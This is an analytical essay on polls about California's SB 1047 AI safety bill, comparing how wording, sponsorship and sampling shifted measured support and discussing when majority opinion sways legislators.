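Senator Wiener told The American Prospect that the Chamber's question was the most manipulative "push poll question" he had ever seen and that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California, a co-sponsor of the bill, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted the financial penalties.

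Davis was right about the new state body and the fines, but not about who would pay the fines or why. The July text does mention start-ups, in a passage about ensuring that they and academic researchers have access to computing power. Wiener exaggerated too, since the bill did contain a new regulator and large penalties.

In his rebuttal, Lovely said that the attorney general could sue if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. That was true of the amended bill, but the July text also let the attorney general seek a penalty for a violation that had hurt nobody. Bold Decision asked its question before the bill was amended, so on this point the Chamber's critics were judging the question against a version that did not yet exist.

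Olle also said it was telling that such leading questions had not produced a majority against the bill. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a quarter of the sample chose "neutral", the middle of Bold Decision's five answers, and most of those who took a side opposed the bill.

### Whether it was a push poll

Professional pollsters use "push poll" in a strict sense, which the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR 2022) gives as political telemarketing disguised as a survey. The callers want to persuade voters rather than measure their opinions, so they contact as many people as possible, sometimes many thousands. They typically ask only a few questions, all strongly negative or all strongly positive, and hide which organisation is calling.

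A message test, by contrast, is a genuine survey that measures how people answer after hearing one side's arguments. AAPOR accepts that campaigns need such surveys and that the language may be as harsh as a political ad's. The usual signs are that the firm identifies itself, asks more than a few questions, mentions both sides in some way, asks about age, education and party, and interviews a random sample of 400 to 1,500 people.

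The Chamber poll was not a push poll by these criteria. Bold Decision identified itself as the pollster, interviewed 1,005 people and reported their answers. A campaign to change minds across California would have had to reach far more voters. The poll does badly on two of AAPOR's criteria, because respondents read only one side of the argument and people who answer online surveys are rarely a random sample. The sampling problem applies equally to AIPI's polls, and AAPOR says its criteria have exceptions.

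People have applied the term "push poll" too broadly in other campaigns. Roll Call's *Please Don't Call It a Push Poll Transgender Edition* (2017) objected when critics used it for a survey of 341 likely voters in one Virginia district. The American Principles Project, a conservative group, had openly commissioned the survey to test messages. The Insights Association, a market research trade body, says that a serious poll can include "push" questions, even ones with incorrect information, without becoming campaign advocacy. The Democratic strategist who criticised the Chamber poll in The American Prospect called its wording a "push question", which is more accurate than calling the whole survey a push poll.

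"Message test" is therefore the better description, but that does not excuse the wording. AAPOR holds message tests to the same ethical standards as other surveys, including the one against false or misleading statements. The sentence about small start-ups and the orders of state bureaucrats was misleading on any reading of the July text.

The poll was not a very informative message test either. To learn whether an argument works, a pollster asks for people's opinion before and after they hear it, as Binder did for the bill's supporters. None of the questions Rosenblatt printed measured support for SB 1047 beforehand, so we can't tell how many people changed their minds. The poll does show how voters responded to an attack that nobody answered, and even then 28 per cent supported the bill. It was misleading to publicise the result as the public's opinion of SB 1047.

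### A poll written with an opponent

Daniel Colson of AIPI wrote the joint poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of AI regulation and opposed the bill. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents choose a test together so that neither side can easily blame the method if it dislikes the result.

Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported SB 1047, described the joint poll as the supporters' response to the Chamber's poll, but AIPI presented it as an answer to critics of the earlier favourable polls.

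AIPI surveyed 1,018 likely voters through online panels on 13 and 14 September. It weighted the answers by education, gender, race, survey engagement and the 2020 election results, and reported a margin of error of ±3.5 points. A simple random sample of about 784 people would have the same margin, and that equivalent sample size is more than twice the one for AIPI's July poll.

In the first question, respondents read that SB 1047 would require developers of large AI models to implement safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance. They also read that it would create a state board to regulate these models and let the attorney general sue over violations. The question thus described in neutral language both the new regulator and the lawsuits, which the Chamber poll had stressed. This was a fair description of the final bill, which had dropped the Division but kept a board.

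Each side then got one argument, 37 words for opponents and 39 for supporters. Opponents argued that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition, innovation and safety research. Supporters argued that future models might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that California had to make sure developers took precautions.

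The second question asked respondents whose arguments they agreed with more. The opponents' case now also included the arguments that lawmakers should focus on AI's current harms and that the national government, rather than the state, should deal with long-term risks.

In the third question, AIPI and Ball named supporters and opponents of the bill. The supporters included most of the state legislature, the Los Angeles Times, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the California branch of a large service workers' union. The opponents included Nancy Pelosi, then San Francisco mayor London Breed, academic and civil society organisations, and many AI start-ups and investors. Respondents also read that critics thought the bill was vague and burdensome and would hurt smaller companies.

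| Question | All voters (%) | Democrats (%) | Independents (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill | 62 to 25 | 68 for | 58 for | 53 for |
| Agree more with supporters' or opponents' arguments | 54 to 28 | 61 to 24 | – | 46 to 35 |
| Agree more with the named supporters or opponents | 48 to 33 | 50 to 32 | 45 to 28 | 47 to 38 |

AIPI and Ball also asked voters about their main disagreement without mentioning the bill. Fifty-four per cent were more worried about people using AI for malicious purposes, and 31 per cent were more worried about power concentrating in large technology companies and closed AI models. So the opponents' argument in the first question appealed to a concern that a sizeable minority shared.

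### Why support shrank from one question to the next

Net support was plus 37 on the first question, plus 26 on the second and plus 15 on the third. These drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Each was 11 points, which would have exceeded the margin of error of about 8.5 points even if AIPI had asked each question of a different sample. The same people answered all three, so the real margin is probably smaller.

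Part of the decline may come from asking respondents whether they agreed with the people promoting a bill rather than whether they supported the bill itself. Someone who wants safety rules might still find the two sides' arguments about equally good, and could honestly answer "support" to one question and "not sure" to another. The 54 and 48 per cent figures are therefore not simply more accurate measurements of the support recorded as 62 per cent in the first question.

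Respondents also read more criticism as they went along, assuming AIPI asked the questions in the order it reported them. They started with one main argument against the bill, about concentrated power and open-source AI. By the end they had also read arguments about current harms, national regulation, vague language, lost innovation and the burden on small companies. The supporters' case gained endorsements, but its main argument was still that powerful AI is dangerous and developers should take precautions.

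The names seem to have affected mainly Democrats. Their net agreement with the supporters fell from plus 37 on the second question to plus 18 on the third, while Republicans' fell only from plus 11 to plus 9. People who know little about an issue often follow politicians they trust. Pelosi and Breed are Democrats, and Musk, on the other side, had endorsed Donald Trump in July.

The third question also added new arguments, so the names may not have caused the whole change. But if those arguments had been the main cause, Republicans' answers should have shifted too, since warnings about burdensome regulation usually appeal to them at least as much as to Democrats. The party figures come from smaller samples than the overall result, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

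The supporters' side lost 8 points between the first question and the second, which added arguments. The opponents gained 3 points and the share choosing neither side rose by 5, so the added arguments mostly left people undecided. On the third question, which included the names, the supporters lost another 6 points and the opponents gained 5.

AIPI took its headline from the first question, on which 2.5 times as many voters supported the bill as opposed it. On the third question, the ratio was about 1.5 and supporters were no longer a majority. The third question is arguably closer to a real campaign, in which voters learn who is on each side, although the two sides rarely get equal space in one.

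### What an opponent's help cannot fix

Ball's involvement makes it hard to claim that AIPI got its majority by leaving out or distorting the opposing case. It may also have increased agreement with the opponents' arguments. When AIPI (2024) asked in July which side's arguments respondents agreed with more, 57 per cent chose the supporters' and 16 per cent the opponents'. In the poll Ball co-wrote, 54 per cent chose the supporters' and 28 per cent the opponents'. Two months of public debate could also explain some of the increase in the opponents' share.

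Ball represented only one kind of opponent, however. The first question included the argument about open-source AI but did not mention jobs or companies leaving California, which the Chamber had emphasised. It also omitted the Chamber's argument that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development, although the second question included a similar point about current harms. A Chamber representative would probably have written a different question, and the result might have been less favourable to the bill.

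One argument can be more persuasive than another of equal length. Biological weapons are easier to picture than the centralisation of power in the AI industry. In the printed version, the supporters' argument also comes right before respondents answer. The question begins with the bill's official name, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which is accurate but sounds like something most people would support.

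AIPI also ran the survey, published the results and chose the headline. It interviewed people only in English and used online panels, which have limits that weighting cannot remove. The university poll reported by USC Today offers some reassurance, since neither side commissioned it and it found net support of +42 in the same month.

Respondents also had little time to think about the bill, even though both sides had agreed on the wording. They read about 150 words on a law that many had probably never heard of and then had to take a position. The 62 per cent is good evidence of the way likely voters respond to a short and reasonably fair summary, but much weaker evidence of how firmly they held their views. The drop to 48 per cent within the same survey suggests that some did not hold them firmly.

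Ball's comments after the veto show that someone could oppose the bill while accepting that the public was wary of AI. In an essay quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that "public sentiment about AI" might make a broad anti-technology alliance the easiest course for safety advocates, but he urged them against it. He proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller measures, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. On the Lawfare podcast, he praised the bill's idea of making companies' safety plans public.

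## How wording and sponsorship moved the answers

Net support for SB 1047 was plus 66 in YouGov's September poll and minus 18 in the Chamber poll. Wording may not account for the whole 84-point gap, because the polls also differed in the population interviewed, the date, the version of the bill, and the options for not taking a side.

| Poll (2024) | Net support | Who answered | Text of the bill at the time | Arguments in the question | Took neither side |
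|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, September | +66 | Registered voters nationwide | Final | None against | 10% ("not sure") |
| AIPI, July | +39 | Californians | 3 July version | For and against | 22% ("not sure") |
| Joint poll, September | +37 | Likely voters in California | Final | For and against | 13% |
| Chamber poll, August | −18 | Likely voters in California | 3 July version | Against only | 26% ("neutral") |

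Any of these differences could change a result on its own. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to change only the wording. None of the pollsters published such a test on SB 1047, so the best substitute is to compare the most similar polls.

### The closest comparisons

YouGov and AIPI polled in the same week of September, after the legislature had finished with the bill. Net support was 29 points higher in YouGov's poll than in AIPI's joint poll with Ball. YouGov's sample was national, but that probably explains little of the gap, since Binder's nearly identical question had produced nearly the same result in California. The wording probably explains more, because only the joint poll mentioned a new state board and included an argument against the bill.

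AIPI's poll of 4 and 5 August is the closest match for the Chamber poll, ending four days before Bold Decision began its interviews. Both firms questioned Californian voters online, and the bill's text was the same during both polls. The 58-point gap in net support was far too large to be sampling error, but the firms also used different panels, and only Bold Decision limited its sample to likely voters.

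In early April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69 per cent supported it and 13 per cent opposed it. Later that month, YouGov asked the same question of a random third of a new sample of 1,000 adult citizens, and 61 per cent supported it and 19 per cent opposed it. Net support had fallen from 56 to 42 percentage points. The date, the sample and the preceding questions had changed, which suggests that such differences can shift results considerably even when the wording stays the same.

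In January 2023 Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and found 55 per cent in favour and 41 per cent against. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a very similar question in April and estimated 70 per cent in favour and 21 per cent against. Net support was 49 points in its poll, compared with 14 in Monmouth's.

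Differences other than question wording can therefore shift net support by roughly 14 to 35 points. If they widened the gap between AIPI's poll and the Chamber's by that much, the wording, the arguments and the order of the questions would account for the remaining 23 to 44 of the 58 points. This estimate is rough because it rests on two comparisons about other subjects. The differences between the firms could also have narrowed the gap, in which case the effect of wording was even larger than 58 points. Still, it is hard to explain the gap plausibly if wording had little effect.

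The choice of middle answer does not explain the reversal either. "Neutral" may attract more respondents than "not sure" because it suits people who have weighed a bill and favour neither side as well as people who know nothing about it. But among those who took a side, 87 per cent supported the bill in YouGov's poll, 75 per cent in AIPI's July poll, 71 per cent in the joint poll and 38 per cent in the Chamber's.

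The polls that gave arguments from both sides had similar results. Net support was plus 39 in July, plus 40 in early August and plus 37 in the joint poll, even though the bill changed in between and Ball helped write the joint poll's question. AIPI ran all three, so they share whatever bias its panels have, but net support in the university poll was similar, at plus 42.

### Should the state or the federal government act?

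Both sides of the SB 1047 debate also asked which level of government should regulate AI, and again got opposite answers. In the Chamber poll, 51 per cent chose the federal government and 25 per cent the state. In the joint poll, 47 per cent wanted California to take the lead and 34 per cent wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. Net support for state action was minus 26 points in the Chamber poll and plus 13 in the joint poll, a difference of 39 points.

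| | Chamber poll, August | Joint poll, September | AIPI, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice | Is policy on safe AI "best addressed" at the federal or the state level? | Should California lead if Congress remains inactive, or should only the federal government regulate AI? | Should California lead on regulating AI, or avoid harsh regulations? |
| Reason for state action | None | None in AIPI's summary | California is a centre of innovation |
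| Reason against it | None | A patchwork of state laws would confuse companies and deter innovation | Overly harsh rules could push companies out |
| Result (%) | 25 state, 51 federal, 24 don't know | 47 California, 34 federal only | 57 lead, 16 avoid, 27 not sure |

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) summarised the question about the federal government in its release on the joint poll instead of quoting it, so respondents may have read slightly different words. The most important difference from Bold Decision's question is the condition "if Congress remains inactive". Bold Decision asked which level of government would be best, while AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if the federal government did nothing.

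A voter who thinks a national law would be ideal but wants California to act until there is one would answer "federal" in the Chamber poll and "California" in the joint poll without changing her mind. The word "only" in the joint poll would make her even less likely to choose the federal government, because she would have to rule out state action. The federal share was 17 points lower in the joint poll than in the Chamber poll, and the state share was 22 points higher, as one would expect if many voters held this view.

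The joint poll also gave respondents a reason to prefer federal action, the patchwork of state laws, while the Chamber poll gave none. That reason alone should have raised the federal share in the joint poll, so the condition about Congress probably had an effect of more than 39 points, unless earlier questions in the Chamber poll had made people more likely to favor federal action. The Chamber poll's respondents had just read about "state bureaucrats" fining small start-ups, which may have made the state look like a poor regulator.

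That priming probably doesn't fully explain the majority for federal leadership. A 2026 national survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania also found a narrow majority for it, 52 per cent, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Californians may differ. In Diffusion's *California AI Compass*, a spring 2025 survey of 1,400 Californians made with the advocacy group TechEquity Collaborative, respondents trusted the state more than the federal government to make rules on AI. Donald Trump was already president, so some respondents may have been judging his administration.

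Rosenblatt summed up the Chamber's result under the heading "Californians want AI policies to be set by the federal government – not California". The first half is a reasonable reading of the 51 per cent. The words "not California" go too far, because nobody had asked those respondents whether the state should stay out if Congress failed to act. Congress had passed no law like SB 1047, so the joint poll came closer to the choice Newsom faced.

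AIPI's July result, 57 per cent for California leading and 16 per cent against, doesn't belong in this comparison, although it looks like even stronger support for state action. The Future of Life Institute sheet shows that the alternative was for California to "avoid harsh regulations", with no mention of the federal government. People who wanted Washington to act had no suitable answer, and those who wanted California to lead with mild rules could have chosen either. The question mostly separated people who worried about too little regulation from people who worried about too much, and the split by party fits that. Democrats favoured leading by 71 per cent to 11, and Republicans by only 38 to 29.

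### What a poll sponsor controls

A poll's sponsor can influence the published result without falsifying any data. The most direct way is to choose the questions and their order, usually with the polling firm. The sponsor can also decide which results to publish and when. Respondents may also answer differently if they know who sponsored the poll, either to please the sponsor or because they distrust it.

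The published documents let readers compare the Chamber poll's mentions of start-ups and bureaucrats with YouGov's mentions of biological weapons and power cuts. They also show that Bold Decision asked about jobs before it asked about the bill. But neither Rosenblatt's memo nor Binder's shows everything respondents had read, and the documents don't show who proposed which words. The Chamber defended its poll's wording, but that doesn't prove that it wrote the question.

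Sponsors also choose whom to poll and when. Economic Security Project Action polled people nationwide about a California bill while the governor was deciding whether to sign it. PPIC, a California research institute, warns in the notes to its September 2024 survey, *Californians and Their Government*, that question wording, question order and timing can affect results. Rosenblatt's memo gives a margin of error but no such warning.

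The documents show much less about decisions to publish. The Future of Life Institute released AIPI's July results two weeks after the interviews. The Chamber waited about as long and publicised its figures just before the final votes. These dates show that both sides used polls in their campaigns, but a poll that a sponsor commissioned and did not publish would leave no trace in the documents.

A sponsor that ran the same poll five times, each with a margin of error of ±5 points, and published just the most favourable result would gain only about 3 points on average. Each poll would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the highest of five results lies on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value. Trying five different questions and publishing the most favourable result could gain much more, because wording can move answers further than chance does. There is no evidence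 that anyone did this with SB 1047.

Readers can check which result from a survey goes into the headline. Economic Security Project Action and AIPI both led with their most favourable figure in September, but they also published the less favourable ones. This is a milder form of selection than withholding them.

The documents show almost nothing about what respondents knew about the sponsor. None of the four polls in the table comes with the invitation or opening screen that respondents saw. Members of online panels usually deal with the panel company rather than its client, so most of them probably didn't know that a trade association or a safety group had sponsored the poll. If so, the sponsors influenced the results mainly through the survey and its publication, rather than through respondents' feelings about them.

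### What experiments on wording have found

Researchers were studying these effects long before anyone polled on AI, mostly with split-ballot experiments. The pollster randomly splits one sample in half and words the question differently for each half. The halves differ only by chance in age, politics and everything else, so a large difference in their answers must come from the wording.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran dozens of such experiments in the 1970s and collected them in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They found that adding only "or oppose" to a question made little difference, but adding a counter-argument often changed the answers. In one experiment, about 32 per cent of respondents said that workers at a unionised company should have to join the union when the alternative was to oppose this, compared with about 23 per cent when the alternative was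 to leave the decision to the individual.

Schuman and Presser also measured agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. About 60 per cent of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while about 57 per cent of another group agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. A third group, asked to choose between the two causes, divided fairly evenly. The polls on SB 1047 largely avoided this problem by offering "support" and "oppose", though a one-sided description may invite agreement in much the same way.

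For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and three colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the "1975 Public Affairs Act", a law that did not exist. About a third gave an opinion. The share fell to a tenth or less when interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion on the matter. Schuman and Presser found a similar drop with real but obscure bills. About three in ten people gave an opinion when the question did not offer "don't know", and about one in ten when it did.

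The gap between the August polls could have appeared even if two thirds of Californians held the same opinion throughout. In a hypothetical case where the other third took their answers entirely from the question, net support would fall by 67 points if all of them moved from support to opposition when the question changed.

The comparison with the fictitious act has limits, because Bishop's respondents knew only a name, while pollsters told people what SB 1047 would do. People who have never heard of a bill can still have firm views on whether companies should test dangerous products, and can apply those views to the description. Their answers change with the wording because the descriptions differ, which isn't the same as making up an answer. However, Rethink Priorities warned that more work was necessary to separate meaningful attitudes from "pseudo-opinions" in its own AI poll.

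In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov tested three versions of a question about pausing AI development and concluded that the wording had little effect. When the question gave no arguments, 57 per cent supported a pause and 22 per cent opposed it. The result was 61 to 19 when it gave only the argument of the technology leaders who had called for a pause, and 60 to 20 when it added a reply from their critics.

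Each version went to only about 330 people, so the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about ±7 points. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of the size that Schuman and Presser found for unions. YouGov also did not test a version with only the critics' arguments, which would have been the closest equivalent of the Chamber poll. Rethink Priorities got a lower figure, 51 to 25, on the same subject with a question that mentioned "some" technology leaders instead of more than a thousand and included other leaders' objections. But it also used a different sample, so its result doesn't show whether the wording caused the difference.

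### What happens when opponents campaign

Ballot measures are the closest thing to a large-scale test of whether early support survives a well-funded opposition campaign. In September 2012, a USC Dornsife and Los Angeles Times poll found that Californians favoured Proposition 37, which would have required labels on genetically modified food, by 61 per cent to 25. Food and seed companies then outspent the measure's supporters by about five to one. By late October its lead in the poll had shrunk to 44 per cent to 42, and in November voters rejected it by 51 per cent to 49.

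Earlier that year, Proposition 29, a tobacco tax, had 67 per cent support in a March poll by PPIC. It lost by less than one point in June after tobacco companies spent more than $40 million against it. In 2016 tobacco companies spent even more against another tax, Proposition 56, but 64 per cent of voters approved it. These three cases do not give a typical rate of decline, but they show that an early lead as large as the one for SB 1047 can either vanish or hold.

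In the survey experiment reported in *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?* (2015), Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan found that changing the description of a ballot measure changed support for it, but the effect largely disappeared when respondents also saw campaign arguments and endorsements. If that holds for polls, wording should matter most when respondents have no information beyond the question, as was the case for many respondents asked about SB 1047.

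In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages lowered support for regulating AI and negative ones raised it. This is direct evidence that a one-sided message can change opinion on AI rules, though people may have firmer views on biological weapons than on the electricity use of data centres.

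*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the effect of naming a law's purpose. In a conjoint experiment in seven countries, people chose between proposals whose features varied at random, which revealed how much each feature counted. The proposed rules would either protect people from harm or promote innovation, be written by governments or technology firms, and be national or international. Respondents preferred rules meant for safety, the purpose that Bold Decision left out of its description.

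Mentioning officials instead of safeguards seems to reduce support most on the right. The consultancy Engagious held focus groups on AI risk in July and August 2026. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general. Focus groups are too small to measure how common such views are, but AIPI's July poll shows the same pattern among Californian Republicans. Sixty-six per cent supported safety measures for advanced AI, but only 36 per cent supported a Frontier Model Division to oversee compliance.

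Other surveys tested whether people still supported regulation when the question mentioned its drawbacks. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that in March 2025, 62 per cent of American voters wanted strict rules to make AI "safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", while 20 per cent preferred fewer rules even if that increased the risks. The question gave a drawback for each option, but its wording still favoured regulation because so few people object to safety and fairness. In a 2026 version that mentioned losing the lead in AI to China, a majority also chose stricter rules.

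The most careful of these surveys is *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. Experts from both sides reviewed the briefings and arguments to make sure each side's case was as strong as possible. Of the 1,202 respondents, 59 to 69 per cent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claim that too much caution would hurt innovation, while 77 to 84 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing. Afterwards, 79 per cent wanted AI systems that make decisions about people's lives to pass a government test before use, almost the same as the 81 per cent in 2024.

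Many respondents must have found both sides convincing and still chosen regulation. So people who tell a pollster that the industry's argument is persuasive would not necessarily vote with the industry. However, unlike SB 1047, the proposal dealt with matters such as hiring, banking and healthcare, where people can picture a computer treating them unfairly. Everyone also read both sides, so the survey does not show how people respond to an argument when they see no reply to it.

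### Two fair readings of the same polls

Supporters of SB 1047 can point out that a majority backed the bill in every published poll that gave Californians both sides' arguments. The result hardly changed when the opposing arguments shifted from "red tape" to the fate of open-source AI, or when an opponent of the bill helped write one version. Opponents outnumbered supporters only in the Chamber poll, which used a one-sided question. On this reading, about six in ten Californians liked the bill once they had heard something from each side.

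Opponents can reply that voters rarely hear both sides equally. One short, hostile description produced a plurality against a bill that had won 65 per cent support in another poll a week earlier. Proposition 37 shows that a real campaign can do the same over two months. On this reading, the six-in-ten majority was never solid and lasted only because nobody had yet spent enough money to change voters' minds.

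The Chamber poll cannot show that the attack message turned supporters into opponents, because there is no published measurement of support before the attack, though the comparison with AIPI's sample makes a change of mind likely. Several polls found a positive first reaction, so the evidence for that is stronger than the evidence about how long it would have lasted under attack.

### An experiment that would separate wording from the rest

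A pollster could have measured the effect of wording with a sample no larger than the ones both sides used. The poll would have surveyed 1,000 likely California voters from one panel in the same week, randomly assigned to two groups. One group would have answered AIPI's early August question. The other would have answered the questions about AI and jobs that preceded the Chamber's question, then the Chamber's question itself. Both groups would have had the same answer choices, including "not sure".

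Any large difference in net support between the groups would then come from the words and their order. If that difference were 45 points, wording would account for 45 of the 58 points between the original polls, and the remaining 13 would come from the panels, the answer options, the dates, the voters each firm chose and chance. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±11 points before weighting, which is only precise enough to tell a small effect from a very large one.

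To find out which words mattered, the pollster would need to test more versions. A sensible design would give everyone the same neutral description of the bill's main duties, then randomly assign them to four groups that read no arguments, only the case for, only the case against, or both. Half of each group would answer the question about jobs before the question about the bill, and half after it. If the group that read both cases answered like the group that read none, that would support the first reading. If only the group that read just the case against turned against the bill, the Chamber's result would be due more to its arguments than to its inaccurate description.

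For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups when opinion is close to even, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25/d²

people. A 10-point difference requires 392 in each group, so four groups need about 1,570 interviews, and more once weighting reduces their precision. A 5-point difference requires four times as many.

Before describing the bill, the pollster should also ask whether people have heard of it, then interview the same people two weeks later without repeating the arguments. Respondents who had only reacted to the wording would often change their answers. To stop a sponsor from choosing which results to release, the firm could publish every version of the question before the first interview and commit to releasing the results for all of them.

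## When majority opinion influences legislation

A California legislator could have learned from a perfectly worded poll how many of her constituents favoured SB 1047, but not whether any of them would hold her vote against her at the next election, because that depends on more than whether they supported the bill.

### Direction, intensity and salience

The direction of an opinion is the side a person takes, its intensity is how strongly they feel, and its salience is how much the issue affects whom they vote for. An intense opinion can have very little salience. For example, someone may detest changing the clocks twice a year but never have chosen a candidate because of it.

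Pollsters usually measure intensity by letting people answer "strongly" or "somewhat". Choosing "strongly" doesn't commit people to anything, and how strongly they say they feel depends on the question as much as which side they take does. In Binder's poll, 55 per cent strongly supported the bill, while 11 per cent did in the Chamber poll. Salience is harder to measure because people have to weigh the issue against everything else they care about.

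AIPI partly measured this in July 2024, when it asked the same Californians about the bill, their legislators and their own votes.

| AIPI's question, July 2024 | For (%) | Against (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you support or oppose the bill? | 59 | 20 | 22 not sure |
| Should your representatives in the legislature vote for or against it? | 47 | 15 | 38 not sure |
| If your state representative supported it, would you be more or less likely to vote for them? | 38 more likely | 16 less likely | 47 no difference |

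Support shrank as the questions moved closer to how people would vote. The most common answer to the last question was that a legislator's support for the bill would not affect the respondent's vote. Even if everyone who answered "more likely" supported the bill, at least 21 points of its 59% support came from people who would not be more likely to vote for a legislator who agreed with them.

Opponents seem to have been more willing to act on their opinion. In the poll, 15 per cent wanted their legislators to vote against the bill, and 16 per cent said they would be less likely to vote for a legislator who backed it. While 47 per cent wanted a vote in favour, 38 per cent said they would be more likely to vote for a legislator who backed it. The totals do not show whether the same people gave both answers, and the differences are small for a poll with a margin of error of ±5.2 points. But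 they fit a common pattern in which the smaller side cares more about the issue.

It also matters to a legislator which voters care about a bill. In the full results published by the Future of Life Institute, 47 per cent of Democrats said they were more likely to vote for a legislator who backed the bill, and 11 per cent said they were less likely. The split was only 30 to 25 among Republicans and 29 to 15 among independents, 56 per cent of whom said it would make no difference. Most of the potential electoral gain therefore came from Democrats, whose votes a Democratic legislator could usually count on anyway. Those votes can still matter because California puts the top two primary candidates on the November ballot regardless of party, so two Democrats can face each other.

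### Why stated intentions overstate real voting

Respondents had answered twelve questions about SB 1047 before reaching the one about their own vote. In a real election, most voters would have to recall the bill unprompted, and they would weigh it against rents, schools, crime and the candidates' parties.

The answer "more likely" also doesn't show how much a bill would affect someone's vote. A voter already certain to support her Democratic legislator can choose it to show that she approves of the bill, and pollsters count her answer the same as one from a voter who would change sides over the bill.

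Voters also have to know about a legislator's vote before they can reward or punish it. Many people cannot name their state legislator, let alone say how that legislator voted on an AI bill. Voters also need a choice between candidates who publicly disagree about the bill. If both candidates supported it, or neither mentioned it, even a voter who cared about nothing else could not act on her preference.

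A rough calculation shows how small the effect on an election could be. In AIPI's poll, "more likely" answers exceeded "less likely" ones by 22 points. If one voter in ten learns how the legislator voted, and one in ten of those who said it would matter changes their vote because of it, the legislator's net gain is 22 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.2 percentage points. Both one-in-ten figures are invented. A gain of 0.2 points could decide a very close race, but most legislative races in California are not close.

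Eight in ten of the Latino voters polled in California said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported regulating AI, but such answers reveal little about priorities. When asked to name the top issues facing the country, the same voters overwhelmingly chose the cost of living, housing costs, and jobs and the economy, according to the Latino Community Foundation's *On the Heels of the Harris-Trump Presidential Debate* (2024). If eight in ten voters really chose candidates by their position on AI, AI would have been among the biggest issues of the 2024 election.

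### Three theories of when the public counts

Political scientists have long tried to explain why legislators sometimes follow a majority that is barely paying attention and sometimes ignore it. James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), started from who pays for a policy and who benefits. For example, a rule might cost four companies $10 million a year each and be worth $2 a year to each of 39 million Californians. The public would gain $78 million a year and the companies would lose $40 million, so the rule would be worth having. But each company would be willing to spend $1 million to stop it, while very few Californians would write a letter to support it for the sake of $2.

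Wilson called the fight over such a rule "entrepreneurial politics". The public will not organise by itself, so the rule passes only if somebody takes up the cause, often after a scandal or disaster has drawn attention to the problem. The usual example is Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety in the 1960s.

SB 1047 fits this description well. It would have imposed duties on a handful of developers to lower the chance of catastrophe, which would benefit everyone but in a way no one would notice. Senator Wiener and the bill's co-sponsors were the entrepreneurs. Wilson's theory implies that the progress of such a bill depends on its champions, while the companies press for concessions at every stage. It also helps explain why opponents talked so much about start-ups and open-source developers. Opposition grew as more people believed the bill would burden them, whatever the text said about who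 was covered.

Pepper Culpepper emphasized voters' attention in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of disputes over company takeovers and related rules in Europe and Japan. Managers usually got their way when voters were not watching, because politicians relied on managers' expertise and settled matters with them in private. Once an issue became prominent, politicians could win votes by opposing business, and lobbying and expertise counted for less.

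On Culpepper's account, companies should do well against a technical AI bill, because few voters follow the subject and legislators know much less about training a frontier model than the companies do. A 60 per cent majority in a poll would make little difference unless those voters started following the subject.

Douglas Arnold gave inattentive voters more weight, arguing in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators consider the opinions voters could form later if a rival or a newspaper told them about a vote. The electoral risk is greatest when voters notice a harm and can trace it to a particular decision by their own representative. A legislator may therefore follow a majority that has never heard of the bill, because an opponent could later use her vote in an advertisement against her.

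A legislator voting on SB 1047 could imagine two ways a future challenger might use her vote against her. If she voted no and an AI model later helped someone carry out a devastating cyberattack, the challenger could blame her for opposing the bill. If she voted yes and a large company left the state, the challenger could blame her for the lost jobs. Neither had happened in 2024, so she had to guess which accusation would hurt her more. AIPI's early August poll suggested that the first would. Seventy per cent of respondents, including 64 per cent of Republicans, agreed most with the supporters' arguments about cyberattacks and biological weapons, while 16 per cent agreed most with the opponents' arguments. On Arnold's account, a cautious legislator who believed those figures would vote yes.

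Culpepper's and Arnold's arguments therefore lead to different expectations about a bill that most voters have never heard of. The legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins over the objections of Google, Meta and OpenAI, which is hard to explain if companies win whenever voters aren't paying attention. But before the final votes, legislators weakened the bill in ways that respondents to AIPI's polls said they did not want, such as by removing the Frontier Model Division.

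Arnold's idea of traceability can explain both. A final vote on an "AI safety" bill is public and easy to explain in an advertisement, whereas a change in the standard of care is neither. A legislator could please the majority with the vote and the companies with the change, and few voters would notice.

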